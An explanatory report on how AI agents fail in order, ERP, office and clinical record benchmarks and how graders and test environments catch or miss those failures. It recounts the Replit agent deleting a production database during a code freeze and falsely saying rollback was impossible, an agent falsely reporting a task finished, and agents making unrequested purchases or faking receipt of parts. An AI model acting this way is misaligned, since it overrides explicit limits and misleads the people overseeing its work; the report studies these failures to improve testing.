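GPT-4.1 checked the order's status before sending the return, and the return was valid. Its mistake was using the only available change on the less important request. An agent can avoid this by listing all its planned writes before sending the first, with the order status each one requires and the status the order will have afterward. Such a list would have shown that the two requests conflict.

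Even the successful agent tried a return that the policy no longer allowed. Huang and colleagues checked 359 retail runs against five rules about order status, matching lists of replacement items, quantities, available product variants and refund destinations. Of the 265 runs that passed the benchmark, 21 broke at least one rule, compared with 19 of the 94 failed runs. In five of the 21, the server never rejected the agent's calls, so the tools didn't fully enforce the written policy. The researchers chose the rules after inspecting the failed runs, and agents may have broken other rules that the researchers didn't check.

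The step that makes a run fail can come before the first error message. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) define the critical step as the earliest failure from which an agent doesn't recover. In the boots task, that would be the return, which the server accepted one step before it rejected the exchange. The researchers had GPT-4o attempt 115 τ-bench retail tasks and classified the critical step in each of the 39 runs that failed.

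| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent lacked information about what the user wanted | 33.3% |
| It didn't follow its instructions or plan | 20.5% |
| It misinterpreted a tool's output | 20.5% |
| It misunderstood the user's goal | 15.4% |
| It had no tool for the request | 5.1% |
| It invented information | 2.6% |
| A system failed | 2.6% |

Two other causes of failure, invalid tool calls and blocks by safety filters, didn't occur in these runs. GPT-4o is an old model and the sample is small, but the absence of invalid calls is consistent with *Claw-Eval*, where the interface accepted most of the calls that led to failure.

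Human annotators took about 20 minutes per retail run to find the critical step. Barke and colleagues also built a system that derives checks from the tool descriptions, the policy and the run itself, and passes any violations to a GPT-5 judge. With this evidence, the judge identified the critical step exactly in 42.7% of the failed retail runs, compared with 29.9% without it. This may help a developer decide where to look first, but a person still has to read the run.

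Newer models do much better on the older τ-bench tasks. Sierra, the company that develops the benchmarks, reported in 2026 that frontier models routinely pass more than 80% of the retail, airline and telecom tasks on the first attempt. Its newer banking test is harder. The agent has to find the relevant policies among about 700 documents and then make the correct changes, such as freezing a card or opening a dispute. Sierra grades the final state of the database, not how convincing the conversation sounds.

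In March 2026, the best model on the banking test, GPT-5.2, passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. Even when it was given the right documents at the start, it passed only about 40%, so searching was just part of the difficulty. The top score has since doubled to 51.3%, held by Qwen3.8 Max in independent tests by Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.6 follows with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%.

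The original airline scores are less reliable. *Anchor* (Rana and Ivanov, 2026) cites a finding that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the original airline tasks, because the grader accepts empty responses. Princeton's *Benchmark* page bases its main results on a cleaned subset of the 50 airline tasks.

### ERP-Bench

Rana and Ivanov built a test, ERP-Bench, in Odoo, an open-source enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. Companies use ERP systems to manage sales, purchasing, stock, production and invoices. The 300 tasks follow 29 workflow patterns, which the researchers developed with ten ERP practitioners.

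In one of the easier tasks, four customers order a total of 32 sound-absorbing panels, due in six to eight days. The company has 27 in stock and sells them for $442.85 each. It must buy at least five more and earn a margin of at least 28.7% on the panels it buys. It has four offers to choose from.

| Delivery | Units per order | Unit price | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 3 to 31 | $380.63 | The margin is only 14% |
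| 6 days | 11 to 31 | $278.72 | None |
| 12 days | 9 to 16 | $253.30 | Too late |
| 18 days | 18 to 31 | $143.53 | Too late |

Buying five panels from the fastest supplier would cost about $1,900, but it would break the margin rule:

$$\frac{442.85 - 380.63}{442.85} \approx 14\%.$$

The reference solution instead buys 11 panels with six-day delivery for about $3,066, at a margin of 37%. The agent also has to create and confirm the four customer orders, link the purchase to the customer orders it serves, and leave unrelated records unchanged.

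Agents either wrote code that called Odoo's API, used a browser tool that describes each page as text, or clicked on screenshots. Each combination of model and interface had five attempts per task. These are the shares of runs that met every constraint.

| Model | Code | Browser | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 59.2% | 12.7% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.1 | 45.7% | 2.8% | 0% (GLM-5V-Turbo) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.5% | 40.1% | 34.0% |
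| Kimi K2.5 | 10.4% | 1.7% | 0% |

The researchers ended testing early for the two combinations that scored 0%. Across the other ten, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of 15,000 runs. In 17.4% of runs, they also found the best possible plan. Plans that met the constraints averaged 93.4 out of 100 for optimality, so agents failed mainly by breaking rules and much less often by choosing an expensive plan. The models date from spring 2026, so current ones would probably score higher.

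Rana and Ivanov sorted the failed runs into five families. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a run can fail in several ways.

| Family | Example | Code | Browser | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand and sales | A customer's order is missing or has the wrong price | 13.1% | 66.0% | 47.4% |
| Timing | Parts arrive after the deadline | 68.9% | 87.2% | 90.5% |
| Sourcing | A purchase is below the supplier's minimum | 42.8% | 89.1% | 85.8% |
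| Manufacturing | Production exceeds a machine's capacity | 35.0% | 19.4% | 21.1% |
| Hygiene and state | A link is broken or an unrelated record has changed | 38.0% | 78.5% | 69.1% |

Timing errors are common with every interface. They resemble the time-limit errors in health records, except that the agent has to work out a future date from several others. In one run, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that it needed 64 new units but scheduled production before the parts could arrive. It then marked the parts as received, ignoring the suppliers' delivery times.

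In the same run, the agent's first production orders became invalid, so it cancelled them and created new ones. This left the purchase orders for the parts linked to the cancelled orders, and the agent then tried to edit the links. Rana and Ivanov argue that it should have cancelled and recreated the purchase orders too, since they depended on the old plan. That is reasonable in a test, but a real supplier may already have shipped the parts, so the agent would need to check before cancelling.

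Agents also repeatedly place unnecessary orders. In one case, GPT-5.5, working from screenshots, recognized that existing stock covered the only order it should accept. It still considered buying 19 units, reasoning that this was "not strictly necessary, but being explicit is important", and then confirmed a purchase order. That order broke rules on margin, timing and price that wouldn't have applied if the agent had bought nothing.

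ERP-Bench penalizes damage to unrelated records only lightly. Let $c$, $o$ and $h$ be the scores out of 100 for constraints, optimality and hygiene. Apart from a few cases that automatically score zero, the total is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0.25c & \text{if } c < 100,\\ 0.25c + 0.60o + 0.15h & \text{if } c = 100. \end{cases}$$

The check on unrelated records counts towards $h$. An agent that changes another customer's details would keep at least 85 points if its plan were otherwise perfect. The fifth failure family groups such changes with broken links and invoicing mistakes, so its percentages don't measure how often agents damaged unrelated records.

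### Comparing the database before and after

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the agent passes only if it makes every expected change and no others. Its 224 tasks run on copies of four office services: Box for files, Slack for messages, Linear for project management, and Google Calendar. As in the read-back described earlier, a program compares the data before and after each run, but it covers the whole database instead of one kind of order. It lists the rows that appeared or disappeared, and it counts a row as modified if the key is the same but the content differs. Each task lists the expected changes and the fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update.

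In one task, Box contains two copies of a file about Argentina's economic crisis, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent has to delete the misfiled copy and tag the other "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. If the agent deleted the wrong copy and tagged the remaining one, a check for one tagged file would still pass. The comparison would reveal the wrong deletion. It would also catch the faulty SQL update, because the request didn't call for the changes to orders 303 and 304.

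Comparing two snapshots of a database doesn't reveal a change that the agent made and then reversed, even if a customer received a message in between. On a live system, the comparison would also include other people's changes, so an audit log that records which account made each change would be more useful.

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models, mostly open or low-cost. When the agents had to work out the interfaces without documentation, DeepSeek-V3.2 passed 76% of the tasks, Gemini 3 Flash 67% and Llama 4 Scout, the weakest, 29%. Giving the agents the documentation for the relevant service raised pass rates by 7 percentage points on average.

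Gemini 3 Flash, one of the tested models, also labelled the errors in a sample of runs with and without documentation. The counts include errors that the agent later corrected.

| Error class | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Faulty reasoning | 53.6% |
| Wrong or invented parameters | 43.3% |
| Other invented facts, actions or results | 36.8% |
| Part of the task left undone | 29.5% |
| Errors in code or format | 19.6% |
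| Wrong endpoint | 10.3% |

With documentation, agents still passed in 54.8% of the runs that had code or format errors, probably because these errors produce messages that an agent can act on. No agent passed after choosing a wrong endpoint or leaving part of the task undone. The six error classes don't separate unwanted changes from other mistakes, so *Agent-Diff* detects collateral damage but doesn't show how common it is.

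Agents also repeatedly report success on tasks they haven't completed. One task required a Box hub, which is a shared collection of files. Box's API had supported hubs only since July 2025. Without documentation, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried an older feature called Collections, got empty replies and reported that it had finished. When given the documentation, it used the correct endpoints and checked the hub's contents before finishing.

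### The Replit incident

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted data from a live production database. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had been using the agent to build an application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a public post and called it unacceptable. He said Replit had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically, and that users could restore their projects from backups.

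Lemkin posted that the agent acted during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin also wrote that a rollback worked, although the agent had reported that it was impossible. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is text the model generated afterwards and is weak evidence of what caused the deletion.

Separating the development and production databases protects production data even when an agent ignores instructions. If an agent in development has no credentials for the production database, a mistaken command can destroy only test data. A transaction would have been weaker protection in this case unless the harness controlled the commit, because an agent that ignores a code freeze can also commit a deletion without checking the row count.

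## Judging how far failures come from the environment

Replit responded to the deletion by changing the agent's environment, so that a mistaken command in development could no longer reach production data. Search tools that sort by date and servers that accept idempotency keys also prevent errors without improving the model. An organization that wants fewer failures therefore has to decide how much to spend on its tools and rules, and how much to expect from a better model.

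### What the claim says

The claim is that when agents have the same language skill, their success depends on five features of the system they work in. Each feature can cause a kind of failure described earlier.

| Feature | A failure it can cause |
|---|---|
| Schema | The agent looks for ostomy output among Procedures, but the hospital stores it as Observations |
| Tools | The agent writes its own web request and sends it to the wrong address |
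| Defaults | An unsorted search lists an old potassium level first |
| Feedback | The error message blames the payload when only the address is wrong |
| Unwritten local rules | The hospital treats a missing HbA1c as overdue, but the instruction doesn't mention this |

Let $S(m, e)$ be the share of tasks that an agent with model $m$ completes in environment $e$. The claim predicts a large difference when the environment changes and the model stays the same:

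$$S(m, e_2) - S(m, e_1).$$

The opposite test keeps the environment and changes the model:

$$S(m_2, e) - S(m_1, e).$$

The effects of the model and the environment both vary with the setting. In Li's tests of writes that timed out, the choice of model explained much of the variation in duplicate writes when a check could show whether the original write had succeeded, but very little when it couldn't. A figure such as "70% of failures come from the environment" therefore can't be interpreted without knowing which models, environments and tasks it covers.

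Prompts complicate both tests. Adding a local rule to the prompt gives the agent information about its environment, while adding an instruction to plan first changes how the model works, and most experiments do both at once.

### The redesigned MedAgentBench agent

Chen and colleagues kept MedAgentBench's tasks and replaced most of what lay between the model and the server. Besides the typed tools and the calculator, they added a tool for submitting the final answer, which made the agent return the number 10 rather than the text "10". In the new prompt, they told the agent to write a detailed plan before its first tool call and to reflect on each result, and they gave examples of well-formed and badly formed answers.

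With GPT-4.1, this agent completed 91.0% of the tasks. The best score in the original study was 69.67%, by Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 with the old design, so the 21-point difference reflects changes in both the design and the model. Chen and colleagues made the fair comparison by testing GPT-4.1 with both designs, but they show the old design's score only as a bar in a chart, not as a number in the text.

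The researchers had tuned the agent's design on tasks it would later be tested on, so they also tested it on 300 new ones. OpenAI's o3 model drafted the new tasks from two patients' records. A physician chose the ten best, and a researcher made 30 versions of each by changing the patient. A different researcher, who hadn't seen the tasks, then ran the agent without adjusting it. The agent completed 88.67% of them, so its design evidently wasn't just fitted to the old tasks.

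The grader caused some of the 34 failures. One task required a patient's average heart rate over the past 6 hours and the past 12 hours. For patients without data, the agent answered -1, but the grader accepted only the pair (-1, -1).

The new tasks also give codes, protocols and the current time in full. They test whether an agent can use good tools and follow explicit rules, but they provide little evidence of how it would cope with unwritten rules.

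The agent's memory provides some evidence on that point. After a failure, the model wrote a short note for its own prompt, and with these notes the agent reached 98.0%. The model and tools stayed the same, so this comparison is cleaner than the one with the original study. But when the model wrote the notes, it was given the grader's output and told to consider "what the evaluation function tests". An agent on a ward wouldn't get this help. The closest equivalent would be a clinician who checks every task and explains each mistake.

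The 98.0% may also include tasks used to write the notes. Chen and colleagues set aside five tasks per family for writing notes and describe the rest as the test set. But the 96.67% they report for the four families that need the most tool calls matches 116 successes out of all 120 tasks in those families, and no whole number of successes out of the 100 test tasks would give that percentage.

The notes show that GPT-4.1 could follow this benchmark's conventions once it had them, as with the missing HbA1c, but not that it could discover them by itself.

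*MedHarnessBench* (2026) varied the harness more systematically. It ran eight agents in three healthcare environments, first with their ordinary software and then with a version built for healthcare. Final success rose in 19 of the 24 combinations of agent and environment, and scores for intermediate steps rose in 22.

The score for intermediate steps and the final success rate sometimes moved in opposite directions. On a set of administrative tasks, the healthcare version of the harness raised GPT-5.4's score for intermediate steps from 54.3% to 63.3% but lowered its final success rate from 26.7% to 10.5%. On PhysicianBench, the final success rate rose from 33.0% to 36.0% while the score for intermediate steps fell. Changing the harness usually helped, but it could also make an agent much worse at completing tasks.

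### Giving smaller models written rules

A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company may have to run a smaller model on its own machines. *Empowering Locally Deployable Medical Agent via State Enhanced Logical Skills* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether written rules can help such models with MedAgentBench without changing their weights.

The SELSM method first has the agent practise each task three times on a simulated server. A larger model, DeepSeek V3.2, judges every step and writes a general rule from it, leaving out patient numbers, addresses and specific values. A rule might explain how to calculate an age or which parameter a search needs.

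When the agent works on a new task, software finds the five most similar practice tasks. It then picks the step from those tasks that best matches the agent's current situation and adds that step's rule to the prompt. The software matches tasks first because the same reply can occur in very different tasks. After a successful search, for example, one task may require a drug order and another only an answer. When Yang and colleagues removed the task-matching stage, the best model's success rate fell from 71.3% to 56.7%.

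The table shows each model without and with SELSM. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Model | Finished properly | Correct | Finished but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.0%, then 100% | 48.7%, then 71.3% | 36.3%, then 28.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.7%, then 94.3% | 51.3%, then 60.3% | 38.3%, then 34.0% |
| GLM4-32B | 65.0%, then 75.7% | 23.7%, then 51.0% | 41.3%, then 24.7% |

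Yang and colleagues describe the main effect as turning hard failures, such as invalid calls and timeouts, into completed but wrong answers. However, total wrong answers also fell for all three models, which is a better result than they describe.

That description more closely fits A-Mem, a competing memory method. A-Mem raised the share of tasks that Qwen3-30B-A3B finished from 85.0% to 100%, but the model's success rate fell from 48.7% to 47.7%. The agent stopped breaking down and gave wrong answers instead. Across the three models, A-Mem lowered average success from 41.2% to 30.4%. Yang and colleagues attribute the drop to A-Mem's use of raw records of past attempts, which can resemble the current task in wording without being relevant to it.

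SELSM helped the weakest model most, by 27 points, and the strongest by 9. With it, GLM4-32B no longer ran out of rounds, but it ended 24.3% of its tasks with an invalid call, up from about 17%. A rule about what to call gives only limited help to a model that can't reliably write a valid call.

These gains support the claim, because the models improved without retraining. But DeepSeek V3.2 wrote the rules, so part of the gain may come from DeepSeek's reasoning rather than from knowledge of the server. Yang and colleagues also used only one simulated environment, and they acknowledge they haven't shown that a second hospital could repeat the process.

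Training can also give a model this kind of knowledge. Knorr and colleagues' small model answered about 20% of questions about one FHIR server correctly before it practised on that server, and 77% afterwards. The server hadn't changed, so training the model can fix some failures that seem to come from the environment.

### The same tasks with different models

Models' scores differ widely even when they all use the same interface. MedAgentBench's original design gave every model the same server, functions and eight rounds, and scores ranged from 4.00% to 69.67%. Stanford HAI lists 62.67% for DeepSeek-V3, 56.33% for GPT-4o-mini and 46.33% for Llama 3.3 70B.

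Newer models have closed most of the gap. *Cura 1T* (2026), which presents a model trained for healthcare, reports MedAgentBench scores of 89.4% for GPT-5.5 and 93.7% for the best frontier model it compares. These models used built-in function calling, so the setup differed from the original. Still, GPT-5.5 scored about as well as GPT-4.1 did with Chen and colleagues' redesign. On these short tasks, a better model and a better interface seem partly interchangeable.

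At first, the model that became Cura 1T often chose the right clinical action, but the server rejected the order because a required field was missing, a code was wrong or the payload didn't match the request. Its developers trained it on synthetic examples of correct writes, along with successful runs of other kinds to preserve its existing skills. They also fixed a mistake in their test setup that had changed the prompt. Together, these changes raised its score from 84.7% to 97.3%. The released version scored 94.0% because it also had to do well on other benchmarks.

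*FHIR-AgentBench* found the opposite, with the agent's design mattering much more than the model. But its four models had similar ability, while only some of its designs let the agent write code. If the test had included one very weak model and five good designs, the choice of model would have seemed to matter more.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored much higher than Opus 5 on *HealthAgentBench*, which shows that a better model can still improve results considerably on longer tasks. Newer models are still uneven across kinds of work, though. Opus 5.5 passed nine of ten pathology tasks but only two of ten that involved MRI scans.

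### Longer clinical tasks

PhysicianBench is a harder test of the claim because its agents already have good tools. Liu and colleagues built its 100 tasks from electronic consultations, in which a specialist reviews a patient's record and answers a primary care physician's question in writing. Eleven physicians reviewed the tasks.

An agent has 14 typed tools and up to 100 turns. If a tool fails, the agent receives the error and can try again. If a search returns too much text, the software cuts the text off, reports how much is missing and suggests filters. The server saves orders, and a program checks them afterwards.

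The tasks contain 670 checkpoints, each testing one step, and an agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint in that task. GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of the tasks and Grok 4.20 completed 5.3%, so the choice of model changed the completion rate by 41 percentage points in the same environment.

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed checkpoints into four categories.

| Category | Example of a failure | Share of failed checkpoints |
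|---|---|---|
| Clinical reasoning | Misinterpreting a result or omitting part of a treatment plan | 50.4% |
| Action execution | Placing the wrong order or none | 18.8% |
| Documentation | Leaving a required element out of the note | 18.4% |
| Data retrieval | Not finding a result that the task depends on | 12.4% |

One run by Claude Opus 4.6 had failures in all four. The patient was a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency, in which the adrenal glands make too little cortisol because they don't get the signal to make it. The agent retrieved her diagnosis code but didn't report it. It then took her raised renin, a kidney enzyme, as evidence of the primary form of the disease, in which the glands themselves are damaged. It recommended fludrocortisone, a drug that isn't indicated for her condition and can raise blood pressure and lower potassium.

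The agent also wrote in its plan that she needed an urgent cardiology referral, but it never created the ServiceRequest. Liu and colleagues use the term "output gap" for cases where the agent names the correct action in its note but doesn't file it. This was the main kind of action failure for the two models they examined in detail. A clinician who reads the note might assume the referral has been ordered.

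Better search tools wouldn't have prevented the wrong diagnosis, because the agent had the relevant records and misread them. The missing referral is harder to classify. The agent had a referral tool and instructions to place orders with such tools. But its task was to develop a plan that included referrals and save the plan to a text file, which an agent could take as a request to write the referral down. The environment also gave no feedback about the omission, because the server can return errors only for orders it receives.

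The 50.4% figure for clinical reasoning is a share of the failures, so it depends on how many checkpoints test each skill. In the version of the adrenal task on Liu and colleagues' project page, three of the six checkpoints test clinical reasoning, and the other categories have one each. If other tasks have a similar mix, an agent that was equally likely to fail any checkpoint would have 50% of its failures in reasoning and about 17% in each of the other categories. The reported shares are close to that, so they don't establish that reasoning is harder for agents than placing orders.

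The label "clinical reasoning" also covers more than bad judgement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 both rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. More often, the agent's answer was broadly right but left out something the grader required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some of these omissions could harm a patient. In other cases, the instruction may not have stated the requirement, which would make the failure partly a problem of unwritten rules.

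### Whether better models make fewer action failures

Liu and colleagues looked at what share of each model's failures were action failures, and inferred that such failures hardly depend on a model's ability. But that share can stay the same even if more able models have fewer action failures.

A rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. The tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. Suppose that each checkpoint has the same chance $p$ of success, independent of the others. A model that completes a share $S$ of the tasks then has

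$$S = p^{6.7}, \qquad p = S^{1/6.7}.$$

If $a$ is the share of its failed checkpoints that involve actions, the expected number of action failures across the benchmark is $670(1-p)a$.

| Model | Tasks completed | Action share of failures | Estimated action failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 19.4% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 17.4% | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 15.3% | 23 |
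| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 19.3% | 33 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.3% | 18.7% | 44 |

By this estimate, Grok makes about three times as many action failures as GPT-5.5, although their shares are almost the same. The estimate assumes that failures are independent, but an early mistake often causes later ones, so the numbers are only a guide. They are still consistent with Liu and colleagues' counts, in which GPT-5.5 had fewer failures than Opus 4.6 in every subgroup of every category, including the output gap.

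The paper attributes GPT-5.5's lead more to consistency than to medical knowledge. Opus 4.6 sometimes contradicted the record, for example by saying a patient took no drug for stomach acid when the record listed one. GPT-5.5 reported what the record contained and was more likely to cover every required item. It also made 42 tool calls per task, compared with 25 for Opus 4.6. But more calls aren't enough by themselves, because Kimi K2.6 made just as many and completed only 17.0% of the tasks.

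Scores for later models would be a better test. In June 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard listed no model newer than GPT-5.5, so it isn't clear whether the output gap has continued to shrink.

### An older model in a restricted environment

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, an agent that works through emergency department cases in a simulated EHR. MIRA runs on GPT-4o and uses OpenAI's o1-preview as a planning tool. GPT-4o had completed 64.00% of MedAgentBench's tasks in the original design.

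The agent, MIRA, questions a simulated patient, orders tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and arranges admission. It has 11 tools with a total of more than 85,000 options. For many fields, the software lets the model write only valid options from a list, a technique called token masking. When MIRA orders a blood test, it can choose only from 246 LOINC codes, so it can't send a request with an invented laboratory code. To find a procedure among more than 80,000, it searches in plain language and picks from the matches.

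MIRA made the correct diagnosis in 88.9% of 574 cases. On a subset of 311, it was correct in 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians who worked with the same simulated patients and tests. The physicians used an unfamiliar interface and ordered fewer blood tests, which may explain part of the difference.

One physician checked 468 of MIRA's prescriptions, for 56 patients. The dose was wrong in 11, the unit in 8 and the route in 15. Three patients had duplicate treatments, which the physician considered clinically reasonable. The route was wrong in only 3% of prescriptions, but patients had more than eight prescriptions each on average, so the share of patients affected could be higher. Token masking ensures that the route exists in the coding system, but the model still chooses which route to use.

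MIRA did worst on pneumonia (72.4%) and urinary tract infections (77.6%), and the physicians also did comparatively badly on both. These cases were probably hard to diagnose from the available information, whatever the interface.

The environment also removed many of the problems agents face in real records. If a patient had the same lab test several times in the first 24 hours, Ferber and colleagues kept only the first result, so MIRA never had to work out which potassium level was the latest. They also excluded cases with missing imaging or blood tests, and every case had one of eight diagnoses.

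The MIRA study did not test GPT-4o on the same cases with ordinary tools, so it can't show how much it helped to allow only valid requests. MedAgentBench's 64.00% can't be compared with MIRA's 88.9%, because the first score measures completed record tasks and the second measures diagnoses. The MIRA study does show that a 2024 model can do well at a long clinical task if the environment is clean and allows only valid requests.

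### Which failures each explanation covers

A failure comes mainly from the environment if models of different ability all fail in the same way and changing the tools or rules prevents it. It comes mainly from the model if some models avoid it in the same environment. Many failures partly fit both descriptions.

| Failure | Main source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Using an old result from an unsorted list | Environment | An instruction to sort removed it in both models that *ART* tested |
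| Resending a write that is still in flight | Environment | All nine of Li's models made duplicates, and a key prevents them |
| Breaking an unwritten rule, as with a missing HbA1c | Environment | One note was enough to correct it |
| Sending a malformed or misdirected order | Both | Typed tools prevent most cases, but weak models still make invalid calls |
| Misreading which orders a condition covers | Both | Clearer wording removes the ambiguity, but the intended reading was the natural one |
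| Naming an order and not filing it | Both | All the models Liu and colleagues tested had action failures, but the best one made fewer |
| Resending a write after losing only the reply | Model | Four of Li's models almost never made duplicates, while GPT-4.1 usually did |
| Misinterpreting a diagnosis or result | Model | It persists when the agent has good tools and the right records |

*ART*'s results show why researchers have to sort errors before they assign a cause. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than GPT-4o-mini on 24-hour averages with the same tools, so the choice of model mattered for that task. Both scored low on threshold questions, and the scores alone can't show whether the models reasoned badly or the instructions left out the limits they needed.

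The environment accounts for more of the failures on short tasks with one right answer, such as finding a value and placing an order according to a stated rule. Typed tools, a calculator and a more detailed prompt raised GPT-4.1's score on these tasks above 90%. Agents on PhysicianBench also had typed tools but still failed more than half of the tasks, and most of the improvement there has come from better models.

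The largest uncertainty concerns the omissions that PhysicianBench counts as clinical reasoning failures. Researchers could test these by running the same models twice, once with the current instructions and once with a list of what every plan must contain, such as dose, monitoring and follow-up. If most of the omissions disappeared, a hospital could prevent them with a template. Otherwise, it would need a better model or a clinician to complete the plan.

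## Testing an agent before it reaches live records

A hospital can't predict from a published score how its own agent will fail, because the hospital's codes, tools and local rules differ from those of any benchmark. It has to try the agent on a copy of its own system first. A good test has six parts, and each reveals errors that the others miss.

| Part of the test | What testers miss without it |
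|---|---|
| A fresh, isolated copy for every run | Orders left over from an earlier run, which change the right answer |
| Tasks with known end states | Orders placed when the right action was to do nothing |
| Writes that the server carries out | Orders that a real server would reject |
| Checks for forbidden changes as well as required ones | Duplicates and damage to other records |
| Repeated runs | Tasks that the agent completes only some of the time |
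| Injected faults | Mistakes after a timeout or an incomplete reply |

### Copies and cases

Suppose an agent correctly orders 30 mEq of potassium in its first run. If that order is still in the record when the second run starts, a careful agent will find it and order nothing, and the grader will mark the run as failed. In PhysicianBench, Liu and colleagues avoid this by starting every task in a new container, an isolated package of software with its own FHIR server and a freshly loaded patient record.

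The test copy of the record system must have no connection to the pharmacy, the laboratory or the messaging system, or a test order could reach a real patient. Otherwise it should match the live system, including its local codes, permissions and untidy records.

Someone then has to decide the correct end state of each case before the agent runs. It helps to write cases that differ in only one fact, as in this invented set for the potassium task.

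| Starting record | Correct new orders |
|---|---|
| Latest potassium 3.2 | 30 mEq of potassium and a test at 8 am |
| Latest potassium 4.1, the one before it 3.2 | None |
| Latest potassium exactly 3.5 | None |
| Latest potassium 3.2, replacement already ordered this morning | No potassium; the hospital's rule decides about the test |
| No potassium result | Whatever the hospital's rule requires |

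An agent that orders potassium for everyone passes only the case where the patient needs it, and an agent that never orders anything fails that case. MedAgentBench doesn't balance the two kinds of case, because few of its tasks require a drug order. An agent that never prescribed anything would lose at most 1% of its score by failing those tasks.

### What MedAgentBench can't see

MedAgentBench acknowledges orders without saving them, so its grader has to check the request the agent sent rather than a saved record. The grader can compare the patient, drug, dose and date in the request with the expected values, which is enough to catch a dose of 300 mEq instead of 30.

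A payload check can't show whether the hospital's server would have accepted the order or how it would have affected other records. In the heparin task, for example, the check would pass the answer that Chen and colleagues expected, even though that answer would leave the old order active.

Unsaved writes also make it impossible to test whether an agent can check its writes by rereading the record. After ordering potassium, an agent that rereads the record finds no order. It might sensibly send the order again or report a failure, but a grader that expects one order and a normal finish would reject both. A developer who tunes an agent on this benchmark therefore has no reason to make it check its writes, and may have a reason to stop it from checking.

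In PhysicianBench, a program searches the saved record for the expected order, checking details such as drug, dose and frequency. This detects a missing order but doesn't by itself reveal an extra one.

### Changes that nobody requested

A grader can apply *Agent-Diff*'s rule, every expected change and no others, by counting records. Let $r(x)$ be the number of new records with content $x$ that the task requires, and $d(x)$ the number that the agent created. A run should pass only if

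$$d(x) = r(x) \quad \text{for every } x.$$

A grader that checks only for the required records tests whether $d(x) \ge r(x)$, so it accepts extra records. Some graders also check that every new record matches an expected one. This check rejects unrelated records but still accepts a second copy of an expected record, because the copy matches too.

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) found this second gap in AppWorld, a widely used benchmark that tests agents in simulated everyday apps. Abrich took correct runs of 48 tasks that change data, repeated the last write in each, and ran the benchmark's own grader on the results.

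The grader passed 39 of the 48 runs. In 33 of those, the repeated call caused no additional write, so it may have been harmless. In the other six, the app saved a duplicate. One of these tasks was to request payment from three coworkers who hadn't paid their share of a dinner, and the edited run sent four requests. The grader matched requests to coworkers by name, and the duplicate matched the same coworker as the original.

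Abrich repaired the tests by adding a one-line count check for each kind of task, such as a requirement for exactly one new request per coworker who still owed money. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted 13 earlier agent runs that had passed the original tests. In one of these, the agent had started playing music that nobody asked for, which neither version of the tests detected.

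WorkArena, which tests agents on business forms in a web browser, can miss changes to fields outside the task. A script in the page sets a flag when the agent makes such a change, but submitting the form loads a new page, which usually erases the flag. When the grader ran once after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. Running it after every entry caught most extra fields, but missed text fields and links to other records when they were filled in last. A repaired version that kept the flag outside the page rejected all 12 edited runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

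Both graders were good at catching missing work. AppWorld's rejected all 168 runs in which Abrich had left something out or changed a value. However, Abrich read the graders' code before choosing the edits, so the study shows that these gaps exist but not how common they are. Abrich also runs a company that makes software for checking the effects of automated actions.

Agents also send duplicate requests without anyone planting the mistake. In AppWorld's published runs from 2024, 249 runs created a payment request, and in 29 of them the agent sent the same request twice. Six of the 29 ended with two identical requests in the database. All 29 failed, some because a test for their task counted the requests. Failing to check for duplicates matters more in training, because three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner payment and would give full reward to a run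 with the duplicate.

### When the grader rejects correct work

Graders sometimes fail an agent wrongly. In the heart rate task, Chen and colleagues' grader rejected a single -1 because it accepted only a pair, though a clinician would have understood the answer. Abrich cites an audit by Dong and colleagues that found errors in 15.3% of 150 sampled failure verdicts from five benchmarks for computer-use agents.

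The simplest fix is to give the agent a submission tool with a separate field for each value, so it can't answer with one number where the grader needs two. If another program will read the agent's answers in production, a wrong format is a real failure, but testers should count it separately from a wrong heart rate.

Testing the grader before the agent also makes sense. A tester can write three scripts, one that does each task correctly, one that does nothing, and one that repeats the last write. The grader should always pass the first script. It should pass the second only on tasks where doing nothing is correct, and fail the third whenever the repeat leaves a duplicate. These tests don't require a language model, and they would have exposed AppWorld's missing count.

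### Guesses and leaked answers

*HealthAgentBench* has protections against agents that pass without doing the work. The correct answers and the grading program are never in the agent's container. Agents can't search the web, and the researchers gave patient files neutral names where possible so that an agent can't look up the source. They also read trial runs to find shortcuts and sent ambiguous tasks back for redesign.

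To keep an agent from passing by guessing, a task often contains several questions, and the agent must get all of them right. An agent that guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has a one in 1,024 chance of passing.

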